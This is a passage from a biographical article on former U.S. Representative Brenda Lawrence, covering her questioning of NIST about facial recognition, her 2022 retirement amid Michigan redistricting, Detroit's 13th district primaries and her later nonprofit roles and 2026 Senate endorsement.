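Lawrence was more specific about AI when the oversight committee examined facial recognition, which uses software to match a person's face against stored photographs. The subject mattered in Detroit, where the police had bought a system that could search live video. Two other Michigan members, Rashida Tlaib and Justin Amash, questioned witnesses about the technology at the first hearing, on 22 May 2019, according to Michigan Public's *Justin Amash, Rashida Tlaib question facial recognition technique used by Detroit police* (2019). The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) does not list Lawrence among the members present.

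At the second hearing, on 4 June, she questioned Charles Romine of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition software. She asked whether independent testing was important for using the technology safely, and he called it essential. She then asked whether NIST had enough money to set the standard for the industry, and reminded him that her seat on the Appropriations Committee gave her some responsibility for its funding.

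Romine replied that NIST had enough for its current program. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Lawrence responded that nothing frustrated her more than officials who told Congress they had everything they needed and later blamed a lack of money for failing to do the job. Romine conceded only that any research organization "can do more with more". Her questions connected her interest in AI to her power over funding as a member of Congress, though neither of them requested a specific sum.

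By the third hearing, on 15 January 2020, NIST had published a study showing that most of the facial recognition algorithms it tested made more false matches for some groups, including women and people of African and Asian descent. Lawrence said that about 67% of her constituents belonged to minorities, so most of them faced a higher risk of misidentification. But Romine said that the most accurate algorithms did not show substantial differences between groups in searches of one face against many. The risk to her constituents therefore depended partly on which software the police used.

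Lawrence cited H.Res. 153 at this hearing and called the current state of AI the "wild, wild west". The U.S. House of Representatives transcript records several rules she wanted:

- Anyone operating surveillance should post a notice with a contact, so that people could ask how it was using their images.
- Companies should have to follow a set process before releasing the data they collected.
- If a company gave police footage from its doorbell cameras, the public should know about the arrangement.
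- The law should prevent anyone from being prosecuted on the strength of a face match alone.

These proposals are much more concrete than the resolution. Notice and disclosure make its call for transparency more specific, and the limit on prosecutions does the same for accountability. Lawrence said that Detroit's police chief, James Craig, had promised her in person that no trial would ever rest solely on facial recognition. She wanted Congress to write such a protection into law so that it would not depend on one chief's word.

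A rule about prosecutions would not have protected people from wrongful arrest. At the May hearing, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies bias in AI, had described an 18-year-old Black man whom police arrested several times after a system misidentified him as a thief in Apple stores. Buolamwini called for a moratorium on police use of the technology. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who answered Lawrence in January, also wanted to pause it until testing and safeguards were adequate. Lawrence preferred ethical standards to telling people not to use the technology, since it was already "here and is moving forward".

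She does not appear to have turned these proposals into a bill. ProPublica's *Bills About Science, Technology, Communications Sponsored by Brenda Lawrence (D-Mich.)* lists only H.Res. 153 and the AIR Act. She has made no documented public statement on AI since leaving Congress.

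## Retirement in 2022 and work since Congress

### The end of the 14th district

Michigan had 14 House seats when Lawrence won her last term in November 2020, but the number fell to 13 after that year's census. An independent commission drew the new district boundaries. Voters had transferred that job from the state legislature to the commission by amending Michigan's constitution in 2018.

In late December 2021 the commission adopted a map that broke up Lawrence's district. The map put Southfield, her home city, in a new 12th district with Dearborn, Livonia and the west side of Detroit. Most of the rest of Detroit went into a new 13th district with the Grosse Pointes and some of the Downriver suburbs south of the city.

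Black residents had been a majority of the voting-age population in two congressional districts under the old map but were a majority in none under the new one, the Associated Press reported. Several Black state legislators sued, arguing that the commission had made it harder for African Americans to elect Black lawmakers. The commissioners answered that Black voters could elect minority candidates without making up half of a district's electorate. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the challenge early in 2022, according to News From The States' *African-American leaders lament loss of Black representation for Detroit*.

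### The announcement and her reasons

Lawrence, then 67, announced her retirement in a video on 4 January 2022, about a week after the commission's vote. According to ClickOnDetroit's transcript (2022), she said that this was her 30th year in elected office and that she had decided after reflecting on her journey and talking with her family. She pointed out that she was the only Black member of Michigan's delegation in either chamber, and said that a new generation of leaders would step up.

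She gave a fuller explanation a month later, in a radio interview covered in WDET's *Lawrence says decision to retire was “death by a million cuts”* (2022). She said she had been thinking about leaving for more than a year. The four years of the Trump administration had been hard, and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 "had a direct impact". Two of her sisters had died within 12 months, leaving her the only one of four siblings still alive. Her husband had reminded her that it was their 50th wedding anniversary and asked, "When is our time?"

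She was angrier about the attack in Roll Call's May 2022 interview, *‘I had the audacity’*. She described running down back staircases to escape a mob and being expected to hide behind a bench. She also regretted not getting to know her Republican colleagues sooner. She told The Gander, a Michigan news site, that House Democrats no longer seemed to trust one another and that the party's fight over the 2021 infrastructure bill had been painful.

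### Whether the new map influenced her

Lawrence said that redistricting played no part in her decision to retire, but some commentators doubted this. Deadline Detroit wrote that the new map would have given her a tough race, and The Gander wrote that she might have had to fight the party's more progressive wing to keep representing Southfield and Detroit. Lawrence criticized the map, telling WDET that it divided the Black population in a way that might leave Michigan with no African American representation.

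Her prospects were better than the commentators suggested. WDET judged that the 12th district looked favorable to her. Rashida Tlaib, the obvious rival, did not announce that she would run there until Lawrence had withdrawn. No incumbent was running in the 13th, so the two sitting members had two safe Democratic seats to choose from. But the 12th held almost two-thirds of Tlaib's existing constituents as well as Lawrence's home city, so both might have wanted it. WXYZ reported that it had not been clear which district Lawrence would choose.

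The timing of Lawrence's announcement is weak evidence of whether the new map led her to retire. She made it a week after the commission's vote, but a member leaving for other reasons might also have waited to see the final map. Her last surviving sister had died in December too. Deadline Detroit noted that one of its columnists, Greg Bowens, had reported that month that she was seriously considering retirement, but this does not show that she decided before she knew the new district lines. Lawrence said she had been thinking about retiring for over a year. If so, she started around the time of the Capitol attack, well before the commission adopted its map, though the map may still have helped her decide.

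In her last year in Congress, Lawrence supported a bill to reform the Postal Service, which the House scheduled for a vote in February, and introduced another to promote wireless charging of electric vehicles on American roads. Before that, she had focused mainly on drinking water. Roll Call's *As Rep. Brenda Lawrence exits, Rep. Rashida Tlaib eyes new district* calls it her signature issue and describes a bill she introduced with Ro Khanna to create a $35 billion trust fund for water and sewer systems.

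### The 2022 primary in the 13th

Lawrence's retirement and Tlaib's move to the 12th District left the 13th District open. Shri Thanedar, a state representative and wealthy businessman who had immigrated from India, was the only declared candidate on the night Lawrence announced her retirement. Keith Williams, chair of the Michigan Democratic Party's Black Caucus, complained that Lawrence "didn't prepare us for her exit", according to WDET's *Rep. Brenda Lawrence’s Retirement Announcement Shakes Up Michigan Congressional Races*.

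Eight Black candidates eventually ran against Thanedar. In July, Williams predicted that they would split the Black vote, according to Michigan Public's *Crowded 13th Congressional District race could leave Michigan without a Black member* (2022). Thanedar put more than $8.1 million of his own money into the campaign and bought a great deal of television advertising.

Lawrence backed Portia Roberson, a lawyer who had worked in the Obama administration and ran Focus: HOPE, a Detroit social service charity. Other leading Democrats, including Detroit mayor Mike Duggan, backed state senator Adam Hollier. Thanedar won on 2 August with 28% of the vote (The Black Wall Street Times, 2022). The table uses vote totals from News From The States, and its last column is the district total minus Detroit.

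| Candidate | Detroit | Rest of district | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shri Thanedar | 10,248 | 12,054 | 22,302 |
| Adam Hollier | 10,170 | 8,343 | 18,513 |
| Portia Roberson | 7,185 | 6,127 | 13,312 |

Thanedar beat Hollier by 78 votes in Detroit and by more than 3,700 in the suburbs. In Taylor, a mostly white Downriver city, he received more votes than Hollier and Roberson combined.

Lawrence blamed the new boundaries, the number of candidates and low turnout. Turnout was about 15% in Detroit, which she called "horrible", and 21% in Taylor. The suburban vote partly supports her complaint about the boundaries. But Black candidates together won about 72% of the vote in the district the commission drew, so the divided field probably mattered more. Hollier and Roberson together won almost 32,000 votes, and either might well have beaten Thanedar if the other had not run.

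Lawrence was partly responsible for that division, since she and Duggan supported different candidates. Jonathan Kinloch, the Democratic chairman in the 13th District, had also backed Roberson and called Lawrence "culpable" for doing too little to help Roberson raise money and campaign outside Detroit. Lawrence replied that she had hosted a fundraiser in Washington and recorded automated calls. Mario Morrow, a Detroit political consultant, agreed that she had helped. More work for Roberson probably would not have solved the problem unless Hollier's supporters had also moved to her.

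Tlaib defeated three Black candidates in the 12th district's primary. In November Thanedar defeated Martell Bivings, a Black Republican, by 71% to 24%, according to Axios (2024).

### Black representation for Detroit

Lawrence's departure in January 2023 left Detroit without a Black member of Congress for the first time since Charles Diggs Jr. took office in January 1955. Michigan still had a Black member because John James, a Republican, won the new 10th district, which covers suburbs in Macomb and Oakland counties but no part of Detroit.

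Lawrence had warned about the city's loss at a rally in a Detroit high school shortly before the November 2022 election. She said that issues directly affecting Black people were often left out of discussions in Congress, and that "If you don't have the Black representation, you don't get a voice." Some voters at the rally disagreed. In Michigan Public's *For the first time in about 70 years*, Carmen Lewis said she wanted someone who would help the city, whatever that person's race.

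In February 2026 Tribou asked Lawrence about Detroit having no Black representation. This time she began with her own district, which had included wealthy suburbs such as the Grosse Pointes as well as Detroit. She said her biggest concern was whether representatives could be "inclusive in their fight for their community" and speak up for people who were not in the room. She added that voters who did not see their representative in the caucuses and committees tied to their needs should "pick someone else".

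In her later answer, she did not name Thanedar. She put more weight on what a representative does and less on race, which brought her closer to Lewis's view. But she did not withdraw her earlier warning, and her reference to caucuses may have been partly about the Congressional Black Caucus, where she had been second vice chair.

Thanedar won again in 2024, after election officials kept Hollier off the primary ballot for having too few valid signatures (Associated Press, 2025). Thanedar lost the next primary, on 4 August 2026, to Donavan McKinney. Huffman (2026) lists McKinney's priorities as universal child care, Medicare for All and getting corporate money out of politics. Corey Williams (2026) reported that the result could give Detroit a Black voice in Congress again.

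McKinney faced T. P. Nykoriak in the November general election, according to CBS News' *McKinney, Nykoriak face off in Michigan's 13th District to replace Thanedar*. McKinney was the strong favorite because the district leans heavily Democratic. If he won, Detroit would again have a Black representative from January 2027, four years after Lawrence left. James ran for governor in 2026 instead of seeking another House term.

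### Roles since January 2023

Lawrence told Roll Call in 2022 that she would be "finding my voice in the private sector" and told WDET that she planned to write a book about her life. Her documented positions since then have been with two nonprofit organizations and a federal agency's advisory council.

| Role | Documented dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chair, Michigan Advisory Committee, US Global Leadership Coalition | From 10 March 2023 | Still listed in May 2026 |
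| Executive director, Spill the Honey | By July 2023 | Unclear |
| Co-chair, Council on Advancing Women in Business, Export-Import Bank | Named July 2023 and July 2024 | Appears to have ended |

The US Global Leadership Coalition (USGLC) campaigns for American spending on diplomacy and foreign aid. Business, religious, nonprofit and political leaders on its Michigan committee make that case to policymakers in the state. Lawrence co-chairs the committee with Hank Meijer, executive chairman of the Meijer supermarket company. In USGLC's *Former Representative Brenda Lawrence to Co-Chair Michigan Advisory Committee* (2023), she said that global hunger and competition with China directly affected Michigan communities. The announcement wrongly describes her as a former chair of the Congressional Black Caucus.

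Spill the Honey uses film and education to promote cooperation between Black and Jewish Americans, so the job continued Lawrence's work with the Congressional Caucus on Black-Jewish Relations. The name comes from the story of a Jewish mother who gave her son a bowl of honey before they were separated in the Holocaust. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Brenda Lawrence's new project Spill the Honey builds Black, Jewish relationships*, Lawrence said she would travel the country and focus on young people. The work included showing *Shared Legacies*, a documentary about the alliance between Black and Jewish activists in the civil rights movement. She worried that famous entertainers and athletes were spreading falsehoods to large audiences, and she wanted people to send in their own stories of the two communities working together.

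Lawrence was executive director of Spill the Honey by 13 July 2023, when the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) used that title in announcing her appointment to its women's council. A year later, the bank described her only as a former congresswoman. EXIM's undated profile, *Hon. Brenda Lawrence*, still lists her as executive director but may be out of date.

The Export-Import Bank is a federal agency that uses loans, loan guarantees and insurance to help American companies sell abroad. Lawrence's council recommended ways for the bank to reach more women in business and take better account of equity goals, according to EXIM's *Export-Import Bank of the United States Announces Members of 2023-2024 Advisory Councils* (2023). She did not work for the bank or decide who received its money. The council had 16 members in her first term and 11 in her second, which covered 2024–2025. When the bank named its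 advisers for 2026–2027, it announced only the two committees that Congress requires it to have. Lawrence is on neither, and EXIM (2026) does not mention the women's council.

### Endorsing Haley Stevens

On 26 February 2026, Lawrence endorsed Haley Stevens for the US Senate, the same day as 14 members of the Congressional Black Caucus. Stevens, a congresswoman from the Detroit suburbs, had cosponsored Lawrence's resolution on artificial intelligence in 2019. The seat was open because Gary Peters, who had beaten Lawrence in the 2012 House primary, was retiring. According to Sivak's *Stevens dings el Sayed for stumping with Democrat opposed by black leaders* (2026), Peters also endorsed Stevens.

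Lawrence's statement appears in Haley Stevens for Senate's *Former Rep. Brenda Lawrence and Slate of Congressional Black Caucus Members Endorse* (2026). She gave three main reasons:

- Stevens had been chief of staff for President Obama's rescue of the auto industry, which Lawrence credited with helping to save 200,000 jobs in Michigan.
- She had fought for Black-owned businesses in Congress.
- She had stood up to Donald Trump.

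The campaign also said that Stevens led among Black voters in every poll of the primary. Stevens was the party establishment's candidate, while Senator Bernie Sanders supported her rival Abdul El-Sayed. Lawrence had also backed other candidates over Sanders in the 2016 and 2020 presidential primaries.

El-Sayed defeated Stevens in the August primary and won the seat in November. Vrabel (2026), in *'I admire his strength'*, refers to him as the incoming senator. Sanders's other two Michigan candidates, McKinney and 7th District House candidate William Lawrence, also won their primaries, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan’s progressive primary candidates take the win* (2026).
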